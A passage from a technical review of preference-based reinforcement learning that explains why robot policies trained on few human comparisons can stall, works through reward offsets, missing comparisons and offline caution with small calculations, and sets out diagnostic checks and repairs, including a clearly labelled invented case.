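Few-shot learning also lost its advantage when *PrefO2O* tested it with far less pre-training data. Both cases suggest that a published saving depends on the settings, tasks and supply of other data as well as the method. STAR's lead over MRN comes from its developers' own experiments, and it too could disappear when others test the method. Running SURF and PEBBLE with their original settings, at both the original budgets and STAR's smaller ones, would help to show why SURF lost its advantage. The likely cause would be scarce labels if SURF won at the original budgets but lost at the smaller ones, and the shared settings if it won at both.

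## Why a policy trained on few comparisons can stand still

Papers usually report a failed policy as a low score, which does not show whether the robot stalled, meaning that it stayed nearly still in a task that requires movement. The sources examined contain no direct case of stalling, although an appendix or video elsewhere may show one. They do describe several related failures, and simple calculations show how having too few comparisons could cause a stall.

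### The closest documented failures

In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained an agent to navigate a maze. Each move took it up, down, left or right by 2% of the maze's width, and a move into a wall left it where it was. They showed a person pairs of random 20-step trips, fitted a reward model to 100 of the answers, and trained a policy on that reward three times. The policy learned only to move downwards.

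An agent that only moves down in a maze stops at the first wall below it, and every later move leaves it in the same place. This fits the results, in which the agent ended at 0.969 of the maximum distance from the goal after 5, 10 and 15 minutes of training, with no variation between runs. Ward and colleagues call a run bad when the agent does not move meaningfully through the maze, which seems to describe these runs.

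They attribute the failure to overfitting, since the reward model gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point. The clips probably made overfitting easy. Even without walls, 20 random steps would typically leave an agent within about a tenth of the maze's width from where it began, so few clips could have shown much of a route.

The same 100 answers gave a much better policy when the researchers grouped similar trips, ranked the groups, and applied each group's rank to all its members. This produced 4,115 comparisons, and the agent ended at a distance of 0.63 to 0.69, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward. Distance is an imperfect measure, because the way through a maze can lead away from the goal. With 200 answers, the agent still ended at 0.90 to 0.94 without grouping, but with grouping it reached about 0.50 after ten minutes of training. The two reward models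 built from 200 answers predicted held-out choices about equally well, at 89.6% and 89.3%, so prediction accuracy would not have revealed the difference between the policies.

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move at a commanded speed, with a language model as the judge. One baseline, LAPP, is an earlier method that asks for a single overall preference between two attempts. LAPP normally adds its learned reward to a hand-written one, which Chen and colleagues left out to make the comparison fair. With 500 pairs and five seeds on each of four terrains, LAPP failed to learn a useful policy.

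The LAPP paper never describes its robot as standing still, and its measurements don't settle whether it did. On flat ground and among obstacles, the robot's speed error grew quickly as the commanded speed rose from 0.4 to 1.0 metres per second. A stationary robot would show this pattern because its error equals the commanded speed, but so would a robot that always moved at the same slow speed. The robot's height and tilt were also biased away from a normal stance, which suggests an unstable posture. Scarce data may not be the main cause of these errors, because the language model's overall preferences agreed with the expert reward only 68% of the time.

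They also trained a policy on a reward for stability alone, which might be expected to produce a stall. The instructions to the judge asked for a constant body height and little pitching or rolling, and a motionless robot satisfies both. With 2,000 pairs and three seeds, the returns were poor, but they again did not describe how the robot moved. A reward for smoothness alone, which favours small changes in action and few stumbles, produced meaningful movement, although the returns were low. A motionless robot could also satisfy that reward, so a reward that permits standing still does not always lead to it.

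Some low scores are evidence against a stall. In Taranovic and colleagues' experiments, several methods with 50 comparisons scored below behaviour cloning, including on the walking robot Walker2d. The usual reward for that task includes one point for every step the robot stays up, so standing still for a full 1,000-step episode earns about 1,000. The policies trained on 50 comparisons averaged at most 235, so they probably fell early. Three policies trained on 500 comparisons averaged between 947 and 1,023, about what a motionless robot would earn. A robot that walks for a few hundred steps and then falls could earn the same, so these averages don't show whether those policies stood still.

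Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. These agents kept moving their paddles but made no progress. One possible reason is that a weak player loses many points and wins few, so comparisons collected only at the start of training would contain a lot of information about losing and very little about winning.

Four mechanisms could cause a policy to stall when comparisons are scarce. The table separates what researchers have observed in experiments from what follows by calculation and what is still conjecture.

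| Mechanism | Observed | Derived | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing comparison | Agents stuck in one part of a maze after few comparisons | A reward model can rank standing above walking although no comparison favours it | Real robots stall for this reason |
| A reward offset | Constant rewards change what offline policies learn when falls end episodes | An offset can make standing worth more than walking | A learned offset has caused a stall |
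| Nearly constant rewards | Learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, with lower returns | A constant reward makes every policy equally good | The result is stillness and not random movement |
| Offline caution | Policies keep to recorded behaviour even when the reward is wrong | Recordings with long pauses can produce a policy that never starts | This explains some published low scores |

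### A missing comparison

Suppose a robot can stand, lunge or walk, and two features describe each behaviour: how upright the robot is and how fast it moves. Standing is (1, 0), lunging is (0.3, 0.8) and walking is (1, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero.

The judge sees one pair and prefers standing to lunging, which is a reasonable choice because the lunge ends in a near-fall. Training moves the weights along the winner's features minus the loser's:

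(1, 0) − (0.3, 0.8) = (0.7, −0.8)

If the first training step has this length, standing scores 0.7 and walking scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, even though the judge expressed no opinion about walking. The lunge was both fast and bad, so the reward model now penalises speed, and walking is even faster than the lunge. Longer training doesn't help, because every later step goes in the same direction and increases standing's lead.

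The next table shows how one more comparison changes the scores. Each row gives the scores after one step from zero weights on all the comparisons listed.

| Comparisons | Weights | Standing | Lunging | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing over lunging | (0.7, −0.8) | 0.70 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Standing over lunging, walking over lunging | (1.4, −0.6) | 1.40 | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| Standing over lunging, walking over standing | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

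A comparison in which walking beats lunging raises walking's score but leaves standing 0.6 ahead, and with further training that lead approaches log 4, or about 1.4. For walking to score higher than standing, the judge has to compare the two directly.

The chance of seeing that pair grows with the number of comparisons. If 10% of the clips show standing and 10% show walking, then 2% of random pairs contain one of each. A set of 50 random pairs has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of containing no such pair, and a set of 200 has a 1.8% chance. If only 1% of the clips show walking, these chances rise to 90% and 67%. If missing this comparison causes stalling, some policies should stall while others trained on the same number of comparisons walk normally.

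Early in training, a robot that moves fast usually falls, so few clips show it moving fast and staying upright. The clips therefore link speed with falling, much as Tien and colleagues' feeding recordings linked a shorter distance to the mouth with success. Some instructions also lead judges to favour stillness. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to rate a Hopper that stood still above one that moved left.

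The example is exact for a linear reward but only suggestive for a neural network. After one comparison, a network could give walking almost any score, depending on its random starting weights. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) ran PEBBLE on small grids in which the agent had to reach the opposite corner. The agent did much better when the untrained reward model happened to give higher rewards towards the goal than when it gave them elsewhere. With few comparisons, whether a walking robot gets a high or low reward may therefore depend on chance.

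### Why the comparison can stay missing

In offline training, the judge can compare walking with standing only if the recordings contain both. In online training, the agent could produce the missing walking clip itself, but something must first lead it to try walking.

According to *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from unreliable labels, a random initial policy often produces pairs of clips that provide little information when compared, so even elementary progress takes many comparisons. PEBBLE's exploration phase is meant to prevent this, but the problem can return later. Once a policy stands still, most new clips show standing, and comparing them provides no information about walking. QPA, the method of Hu and colleagues, would be especially prone to this problem because it compares only recent behaviour.

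*PB²* gives an example of this kind of trap in a maze. A scripted teacher gave higher rewards along the correct corridors, and QPA and PB² started from the same four comparisons. Both methods' reward models then wrongly favoured the upper left of the maze. QPA's agent kept going there, so the new comparisons mostly showed the same region. After 20 comparisons, the agent was still trapped.

PB² trains three agents that share one reward model. One agent simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for behaving differently:

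bonus = λ log q(i | s)

Here q(i | s) is the probability that a classifier assigns to agent i in state s, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The logarithm of q is −1.10 if the classifier cannot distinguish the three agents (q = 1/3) and −0.11 if it assigns 90% probability to agent i. With λ at 0.5, the setting for the mazes, an agent identified with 90% probability gets about 0.5 more per step than one the classifier cannot distinguish, before the software rescales the bonus. An agent gets the bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the first agent's, which discourages behaviour that is distinctive but has a low learned return.

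By the twelfth comparison, one of the three agents had found a better route. The judge could now compare that route with the old behaviour, like comparing a clip of walking with one of standing. The judge's answers corrected the shared reward model, and by the sixteenth comparison all three followed the new route.

The QPA agent was trapped but not stationary, and the example is a single illustrated run. The average scores over five seeds are less dramatic:

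| Comparisons in the maze | PB² | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.9 ± 3.6 | 30.7 ± 37.0 |
| 12 | 85.0 ± 45.3 | 63.6 ± 55.0 |
| 16 | 132.2 ± 28.7 | 116.4 ± 18.5 |
| 20 | 146.1 ± 29.3 | 110.6 ± 14.2 |

QPA's average did not improve between 16 and 20 comparisons, which is consistent with a trap, but the runs varied too much to be sure. With eight comparisons, PB² had a lower average than QPA. On a simpler navigation task without walls, QPA caught up by the tenth comparison, so a single agent does not always get stuck.

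Similar clips cause a second problem, because judges find them hard to rank. *PB²* tested this with a teacher that answered at random when two clips had returns within 10% of each other. On Walker-walk with 100 comparisons, PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well on the walking and running tasks. Two clips of a motionless robot are nearly identical, so a stalled agent might get only random answers to its remaining comparisons.

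A stall may not be permanent, because SAC, the algorithm that all these methods use, rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The policy may step forward by chance, and the judge may then see that step in a comparison. Whether this happens before the comparisons run out will depend on how hard the first step is. It is harder for a legged robot, which has to coordinate several joints to move forward, than for a point in a maze, which moves when pushed at all.

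### An offset that comparisons cannot fix

Standing can also earn more total reward than walking when the reward model ranks every segment correctly. Suppose the model gives 0.2 per step for standing and 1.0 per step for walking, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. If the robot can stand indefinitely but can walk for only 150 steps before it falls, standing earns 200 per episode and walking earns 150.

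| Behaviour | Reward per step | Steps | Total | Total after subtracting 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | −100 |
| Walking, then falling | 1.0 | 150 | 150 | 105 |

Standing is the better choice under the original rewards, but walking becomes better if 0.3 is subtracted from the reward at every step. Subtracting anything more than about 0.06 reverses the order. No number of comparisons between equally long segments can determine which version is right, because subtracting a constant from every step's reward changes both segments' totals by the same amount.

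The table adds up rewards without discounting, whereas most algorithms give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of γ, a constant reward r over n steps is worth

r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, standing is worth 20 and walking is worth 78, so walking is worth more without any subtraction. Standing is worth more only if the robot falls within about 22 steps. This could still happen early in training, when every attempt to walk ends quickly. A policy that settles on standing then may never practise enough to walk further.

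Discounting protects less when the learned rewards are close together. Suppose the model gives 0.90 per step for standing and 0.95 for walking. Walking still ranks higher, but standing for the full episode has a discounted return of 90, while walking for 150 steps has a return of only 74. A reward model trained on few comparisons may well produce such small differences, so a high offset combined with nearly constant rewards is worse than either alone.

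A constant offset in the reward matters only if the robot's behaviour can change the length of an episode. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite always last 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's total by the same amount, and a stall in one of those tasks must have another cause. Hopper and Walker2d can end early, and Shin and colleagues' constant-reward controls on Hopper confirm that an offset can affect learning in such tasks. But the positive constant made those policies hop better, so this result is not evidence that an offset causes stalling.

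Chen and colleagues' method happens to remove the offset. Its reward is the current state's score minus the previous state's, so any constant added to both cancels. When they made the same change to LAPP, training often levelled off early or became unstable, so an offset was probably not the only reason LAPP failed.

### Rewards that are nearly constant

If every state has the same reward and episodes have a fixed length, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, including one that stands still. Verma and Kambhampati call such a reward degenerate, and they conjecture that fewer comparisons leave room for more degenerate solutions. Evaluating this conjecture requires distinguishing constant rewards from wrong ones.

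A constant reward fits clear preferences badly. It predicts a 50% chance for each answer, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every comparison. Even a single clear answer pushes the reward model away from it. When comparisons are few, many rewards fit the answers well but differ on everything else. Some of these may favour standing still, but most are not constant.

A reward can remain constant if training fails. In Verma and Kambhampati's experiments on a 7 × 7 grid, with three runs per method, a reward model whose weights all started at zero led to poor performance. They present this as a result about starting rewards, but the network may simply have been unable to learn:

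1. When all the weights are zero, the last hidden layer gives the same output for every state.
2. In a comparison of equally long segments, these identical outputs cancel, so the weights of the final layer do not change.
3. Because the final layer's weights remain at zero, no correction reaches the earlier layers.

The reward therefore stays constant however many comparisons the judge answers. Another of their results supports this reading. Before the first comparison, their recommended method trains the reward model to give every visited state the same reward, such as 0.4. It did better than the other starting points even though it also starts from an almost constant reward. A constant initial reward seems harmless as long as the network can move away from it.

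Milder versions occur with properly trained models. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range and led to poor policies on two Walker tasks, though not to a stall. In another, the pretrained policy averaged 601 out of a possible 1,000 on the Walker tasks when fine-tuned with an ordinary reward model, compared with 795 for their own method.

Nearly constant rewards could still keep a robot in place because SAC also rewards randomness. It maximises reward plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. PB² starts α at 0.1. At that value, narrowing the spread of a single control by a factor of 2.7 lowers the entropy by 1 and the objective by 0.1 per step. If coordinated walking requires that narrowing but its reward is only 0.06 per step higher than that of random twitching, the policy scores higher by twitching,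 which rarely moves the robot anywhere.

The effect may be even stronger during testing, because researchers often replace SAC's random actions with their average. The average action of a nearly untrained policy is typically close to zero force. A point in a maze would then barely move, while a Walker would probably slump to the ground.

This explanation is conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. SAC usually adjusts α during training, so the penalty on coordinated movement can shrink. STAR's label smoothing aims for a reward gap of only about 0.06 per step between two 50-step segments, yet agents trained with STAR learned to walk and run from few comparisons, so small differences in reward can be enough for learning.

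### Caution in offline training

Offline algorithms can keep a policy close to recorded behaviour even when the reward is wrong, an effect called the "survival instinct". If the recordings contain a lot of standing, a policy trained on a weak reward may also stand still.

Suppose there are 100 recordings of 1,000 steps each. In half of them the robot stands throughout, and in the other half it stands for ten steps and then starts to walk. The recordings contain 50 × 1,000 + 50 × 10 = 50,500 actions that keep the robot standing and only 50 that start a walk. A policy that copies these proportions has about a 0.1% chance of starting to walk at each step, so it stands for about 1,000 steps on average. A policy that always takes the most common action when standing never starts to walk, even though half of the recordings show walking.

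Comparisons can correct this, but only if their effect is large. The starting action is outnumbered 1,010 to 1, so under AWR its advantage must exceed that of standing by about 6.9 times the algorithm's parameter β before it carries the most weight. A reward model that scores standing and walking nearly equally is unlikely to produce such a gap unless β is very small.

The calculation depends on recordings with long pauses, which a person operating a robot by remote control might easily produce. Other recordings lead to different failures. Yang and colleagues tested five earlier offline methods on recordings from an agent that sought out unfamiliar states. With 2,000 comparisons, the five methods scored between 199 and 220 on walking with the Walker. On standing, they scored between 394 and 437, while Yang and colleagues' method reached 980. If the earlier methods could not stand steadily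 when that was the goal, their low walking scores probably don't come from robots standing still.

In a simpler task from the same experiments, a point mass had to reach one of the four corners of a square. Yang and colleagues' method scored between 598 and 927 for three of the corners but only 6 for the bottom right. They attribute the low score mainly to uneven coverage in the recordings and the limited information in the comparisons. The mass could have scored 6 by never leaving its starting point or by going straight to the wrong corner, and its position over time would show which happened.

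## Diagnosing and repairing a stalled policy

More comparisons will repair a stalled policy only if the comparisons caused the stall. The learning algorithm or the rules for ending an episode can also leave a robot standing still, and new labels would fix neither. Nobody seems to have tested the following sequence of checks as a whole, but each check is based on a published experiment or simple arithmetic.

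1. Watch the policy, and measure how far it travels and how much of the time it stays still.
2. Train the same algorithm on the true reward, or on a simple reward for movement. If that policy also stalls, the comparisons are probably not the cause.
3. Use the reward model to score recordings of standing, falling, random motion and the desired motion.
4. If standing scores highest, count the comparisons in which it loses to useful movement, and check whether an ensemble of reward models disagrees about such pairs.
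5. If the desired motion scores highest, inspect exploration, value learning and the way episodes end.
6. Make one repair at a time, and test it by training a new policy from scratch.

### Confirming the stall

Straight-line distance from the starting point reveals a robot that rocks on the spot. The share of steps below a low speed, such as 5% of the target speed, distinguishes a robot that stood still throughout from one that walked in a circle. Someone still has to watch the video, because these measures can't distinguish a robot standing still from one lying on its back. With SAC, both the random actions used in training and the average actions used in testing need checking, since the robot may move under only one of them.

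The control in step 2 should change only the reward. If the task has no true reward, use of forward speed, capped at a limit, is enough. The resulting gait may be ugly, but the control only tests whether this algorithm can make this robot move at all. The control policy also provides recordings of movement for step 3.

Even if a control policy trained on the true reward moves, the algorithm may still be part of the problem, because a learned reward can be harder to maximise than the true one. Tien and colleagues trained Half-Cheetah policies on rewards learned from datasets of three sizes. They then scored those policies, and one trained on the true reward, using both the learned and the true reward.

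| Comparisons | Learned reward, preference-trained policy | Learned reward, true-reward policy | True reward, preference-trained policy | True reward, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

The reward learned from 780 comparisons was wrong, because it gave the worse policy the higher score. The reward learned from 52,326 comparisons scored the better policy more than four times as high as the worse one, so reinforcement learning had failed to find behaviour that scored well under that reward. Tien and colleagues expected more careful tuning and longer training to fix this. Someone who looked only at the true returns might have blamed the labels, because the policy got worse when the number of comparisons rose from 7,140 to 52,326.

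### When standing scores highest

Speed and height can be used to sort most recorded segments into standing, falling and useful movement, so counting the relevant comparisons takes little work. If there are few or no comparisons in which standing loses to useful movement, someone has to collect them. If standing often wins, the judge may have wanted stillness or read the instructions as a warning against falls, and clearer instructions should come before more labels.

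A third possibility is that the right comparisons exist but the reward model has not learned them. As a quick test, Brown and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks every pair correctly if the loss summed over all comparisons is below log 2, or 0.693, because a single wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least log 2. Ties and contradictory answers make this test too strict, but it is also easy to check the important pairs one by one. If the model ranks them wrongly, training it longer costs less than collecting new labels.

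Selecting pairs by disagreement will probably find the missing ones if the reward models in an ensemble disagree about whether walking is better than standing, but a person has to choose the pairs if the models all wrongly favour standing.

The reward is also wrong if it scores falling or random motion highest, even though the policy has not learned either behavior. The same inspection of the comparisons applies.

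### When the desired motion scores highest

If the agent's stored experience contains no attempt at the desired motion, exploration is the likely problem. If the agent has walked and then stopped, its action values are more suspect. Starting a new agent from the control policy's weights can help confirm the diagnosis, but its action values need some training on the walking policy first, or it may lose its gait for an unrelated reason. If the new agent keeps walking under the learned reward, the original agent only needed help discovering how to walk. If it drifts back to standing, the problem is in the action values, the episode endings or the reward.

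Time limits are a common source of wrong values. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that a state is not terminal just because a practical time limit stops the episode there. A robot still walking at the last step would have kept walking, and its value should include the reward it would have earned. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. If the software treats the time limit as terminal and the agent cannot see the clock, the learned value falls to about 91 with 1,000-step episodes and about 34 with 50-step episodes. The agent then gives too little weight to later rewards, so they are less likely to make up for a slow, clumsy start to a walk.

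Real endings, such as falls, can also mislead in another way. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, points out that the rule for ending an episode contains information about the task. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a reward model only has to learn that rewards are positive. The documentation therefore recommends fixed-length episodes, and the library stops with an error if someone trains its preference-based method without them.

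Fixed-length episodes remove the effect of an arbitrary reward offset but do not guarantee that the robot will move. Suppose walking earns 0.66 per step and ends in a fall after 120 steps, while standing earns 0.62 per step for 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking is worth 46 and standing 62 if the episode ends at the fall. If the episode continues and lying down earns 0.05 per step, walking is still worth only 48. Adding a constant to every reward can no longer change the order, so the robot needs a way to practise walking for longer before it falls. Fixed-length episodes also slow learning, because the robot spends part of its practice lying on the ground.

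### Matching the repair to the finding

| Finding | Repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rarely loses to useful movement | Targeted comparisons between the two | Someone has to find or make clips of useful movement |
| The recordings contain no useful movement | Demonstrations, as in LEOPARD | A person or program has to be able to do the task |
| The reward model ranks its own training pairs wrongly | Longer training | Overfitting |
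| Walking earns more per step but loses because a fall ends the episode | Fixed-length episodes | Slower practice |
| The software treats time limits as real endings | Corrected value calculation | None, apart from repeating the training |
| Reward models disagree widely, or action values are far too high | Regularisation, as in STAR | Less freedom to learn unusual behaviour |
| The desired motion scores highest but the agent never tries it | An exploration phase, or a bonus for new behaviour | More practice, which is costly on a physical robot |

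Brown and colleagues also use a regulariser that penalises abrupt changes in reward along a recording. They found it made the reward easier for an agent to learn from, which could help a robot that must pass through several awkward postures before it can walk.

Adding the specific comparisons a dataset lacks may not be enough to repair a stalled policy. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten attempts from their latest policy and compared them with each other and with the original recordings, which included good behaviour. They then fine-tuned the reward model and the policy on the enlarged dataset. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted choices very well, and the policy still performed poorly. Training from scratch on the same comparisons might have worked better, because each round continued from the old weights.

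*RENEW* (2026) gives more encouraging but less direct evidence. It uses comparisons to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Fine-tuning on comparisons reduced the model's errors in regions that a policy could exploit, and choosing comparisons actively was more efficient than choosing them uniformly. However, the main experiments used small, discrete environments and a program that answered up to a million comparisons, far more than a person could.

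### A worked case with invented numbers

The numbers in this case are invented. A team trains a two-legged robot ten times, each time on a new set of 100 comparisons, and six policies stall. One of these moves an average of 0.3 metres in 1,000 steps and is stationary 94% of the time. With forward speed as the reward, the same algorithm produces a policy that walks 14 metres, so the algorithm can train this robot to walk.

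The team then scores four kinds of recording with the average of five reward models:

| Behaviour | Invented reward per step | Steps before the episode ends | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.62 | 1,000 | 62.0 |
| Falling | 0.05 | 60 | 2.3 |
| Random motion | 0.21 | 90 | 12.5 |
| Walking | 0.58 | 1,000 | 58.0 |

Standing scores highest both per step and over the whole episode. Fixed-length episodes would not help, because both standing and walking already last 1,000 steps. Of the 100 comparisons, standing is preferred to a fall in 41, and useful movement is preferred to standing in one.

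For a typical pair of 50-step clips, the five reward models predict a 5%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 40% chance that walking is preferred to standing, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The standard deviation is 0.30 for many pairs of different falls, so choosing pairs by disagreement would put the next labels on falls. The team therefore picks 20 pairs of walking and standing clips by hand, taking the walking clips from the policy trained on forward speed. The judge prefers walking in 18 of them.

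Any 20 extra labels might have helped, so the team also collects 20 random comparisons as a control. It retrains the reward models on each enlarged dataset, freezes them, and trains new policies from random starting weights.

| Invented training data | Comparisons per run | Policies that stall |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 100 | 6 of 10 |
| With 20 random comparisons | 120 | 5 of 10 |
| With 20 targeted comparisons | 120 | 0 of 10 |

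If targeted and random comparisons worked equally well, all five stalls would fall in the random group only about 1.6% of the time, so the choice of pairs probably mattered more than the number. The team still has to watch the new policies, because the judge saw only how a speed-trained robot walks and might dislike what the new policies do.

### Why a repair needs a new agent

The stalled agent is a poor test of a repaired reward. Its stored experience is mostly of standing still, so it may not move even if the new reward is good. Conversely, an agent trained throughout labelling may move well under a bad final reward if it learned to move under earlier versions of the reward.

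McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested how often a learned reward that worked for its original agent failed when used to train a new one. They trained a Half-Cheetah on 2,000 scripted comparisons of 50-step segments, with answers drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then froze the reward model, trained a new agent from random starting weights with the same algorithm, and measured its true return. They varied only how much the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, with totals from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents per reward model.

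As the original agent practised more, its performance improved, but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reason is the range of behaviour in the clips. In an example with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good behaviour, while in one with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. A new agent starts out badly, so it needs a reward that scores slightly less bad behaviour above bad behaviour. For a stalled robot, this suggests that the targeted comparisons should include clumsy first steps as well as fluent walking.

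The same change had no such effect in a small grid where the agent had to reach a corner. In a larger grid, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the recordings contained little of the other room. A single reward model sometimes mistakenly gave very high rewards there. New agents trained on single reward models performed inconsistently, and some earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. Averaging barely affected the original agents, so their scores would not have revealed the problem. McKinney and colleagues caution that these tasks are simple and that the remedies may not work on larger ones.

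Training five new agents on each reward model also helps to locate a remaining fault. If all five stall, the reward is the likely cause, while a single stall suggests bad luck in training. The reward model's prediction accuracy cannot replace this test. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of image captions, retraining the reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

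A failed relearning test matters less to someone who needs only the existing policy in its current environment. It matters for a repair because the repair has to work on an agent that has not already learned the task.

### Catastrophic reward forgetting

A robot can also lose a skill it once had. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found that when people adapt a working reward model to a new style with a few comparisons, the model can overfit to those comparisons and lose much of what it had learned about the original task. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

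In the first example, a simulated arm could already close a drawer, and 200 scripted comparisons favoured closing it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high rewards only to a narrow set of states. The policy learned to avoid the left side but no longer closed the drawer reliably, and might instead push the table from the right.

FLoRA, their repair, freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each hidden layer:

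output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W contains the frozen weights, and A and B are two thin matrices trained on the new comparisons. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights, while A and B together have 8,192 at the setting the researchers used. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until training begins.

The next table shows average returns over five runs. "Original" is the reward for the old task and "style" is the reward for the new request.

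| Task | New comparisons | Original, fine-tuning | Original, FLoRA | Style, fine-tuning | Style, FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 200 | 210 | 1,044 | −22 | −13 |
| Drawer Close | 200 | 2,971 | 3,576 | −18 | −94 |
| Walker | 100 | 333 | 686 | 864 | 917 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 319 | 450 | −45 | −41 |

FLoRA kept more of the original task performance in all four cases. On Drawer Close, however, the runs varied too much for the difference to mean much, and fine-tuning followed the new style better. The published table of returns omits the unadapted reward model, so it does not show how much performance each method lost.

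A test on a physical arm shows how forgetting differs from stalling. The new style was to close a drawer slowly, and a motionless arm would satisfy the preference for slowness perfectly. The fine-tuned policy pushed the drawer only 0.05 cm on average over six attempts, compared with 2.58 cm for FLoRA. But it had not stalled, since its arm moved at 2.3 cm per second, faster than FLoRA's 1.8. Measuring only the arm's speed would therefore have missed the policy's failure to close the drawer.

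Forgetting is easy to check because it requires an earlier reward model that worked, and the new model can be compared with it. If the old model gives high scores to behavior that completes the original task and the new one does not, the adaptation caused the damage. FLoRA's correction may be too small when the new request needs a large change in the reward. Mixing the old comparisons back into training is another possible repair, but only if someone kept them.

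### Rewards that depend on irrelevant features

A reward model can also learn to reward something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, meaning causal confusion during reward learning. It mentions a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents could learn to run right instead of collecting it.

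The policy usually moves in the wrong way, like the spinning Reacher in Tien and colleagues' experiments. More labels of the same kind help little. Raising the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 increased the Reacher's success rate only from 4% to 10%.

Calculating how the learned reward changed with small changes in each input revealed the cause of the spinning. The reward rose slightly with joint speed, because fast movement and high reward had gone together slightly more often than not in the recordings. Spinning made the joint speeds so large that even this slight effect produced a high reward. The same calculation can help diagnose a stalled robot. If the reward falls as forward speed rises while the robot is upright, the reward model has probably linked speed with falling.

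Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the Reacher task. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input, the distance between spoon and mouth, was one the task needs. A walking robot also needs forward speed as an input, so a stall of this kind calls for comparisons that show fast, upright movement.

Adding an input can also help. Scratching an itch requires the right contact, force and movement together, and the reward model failed to learn this combination even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

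A penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour made matters worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. Removing relevant inputs from the reward model can also do great harm. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs.
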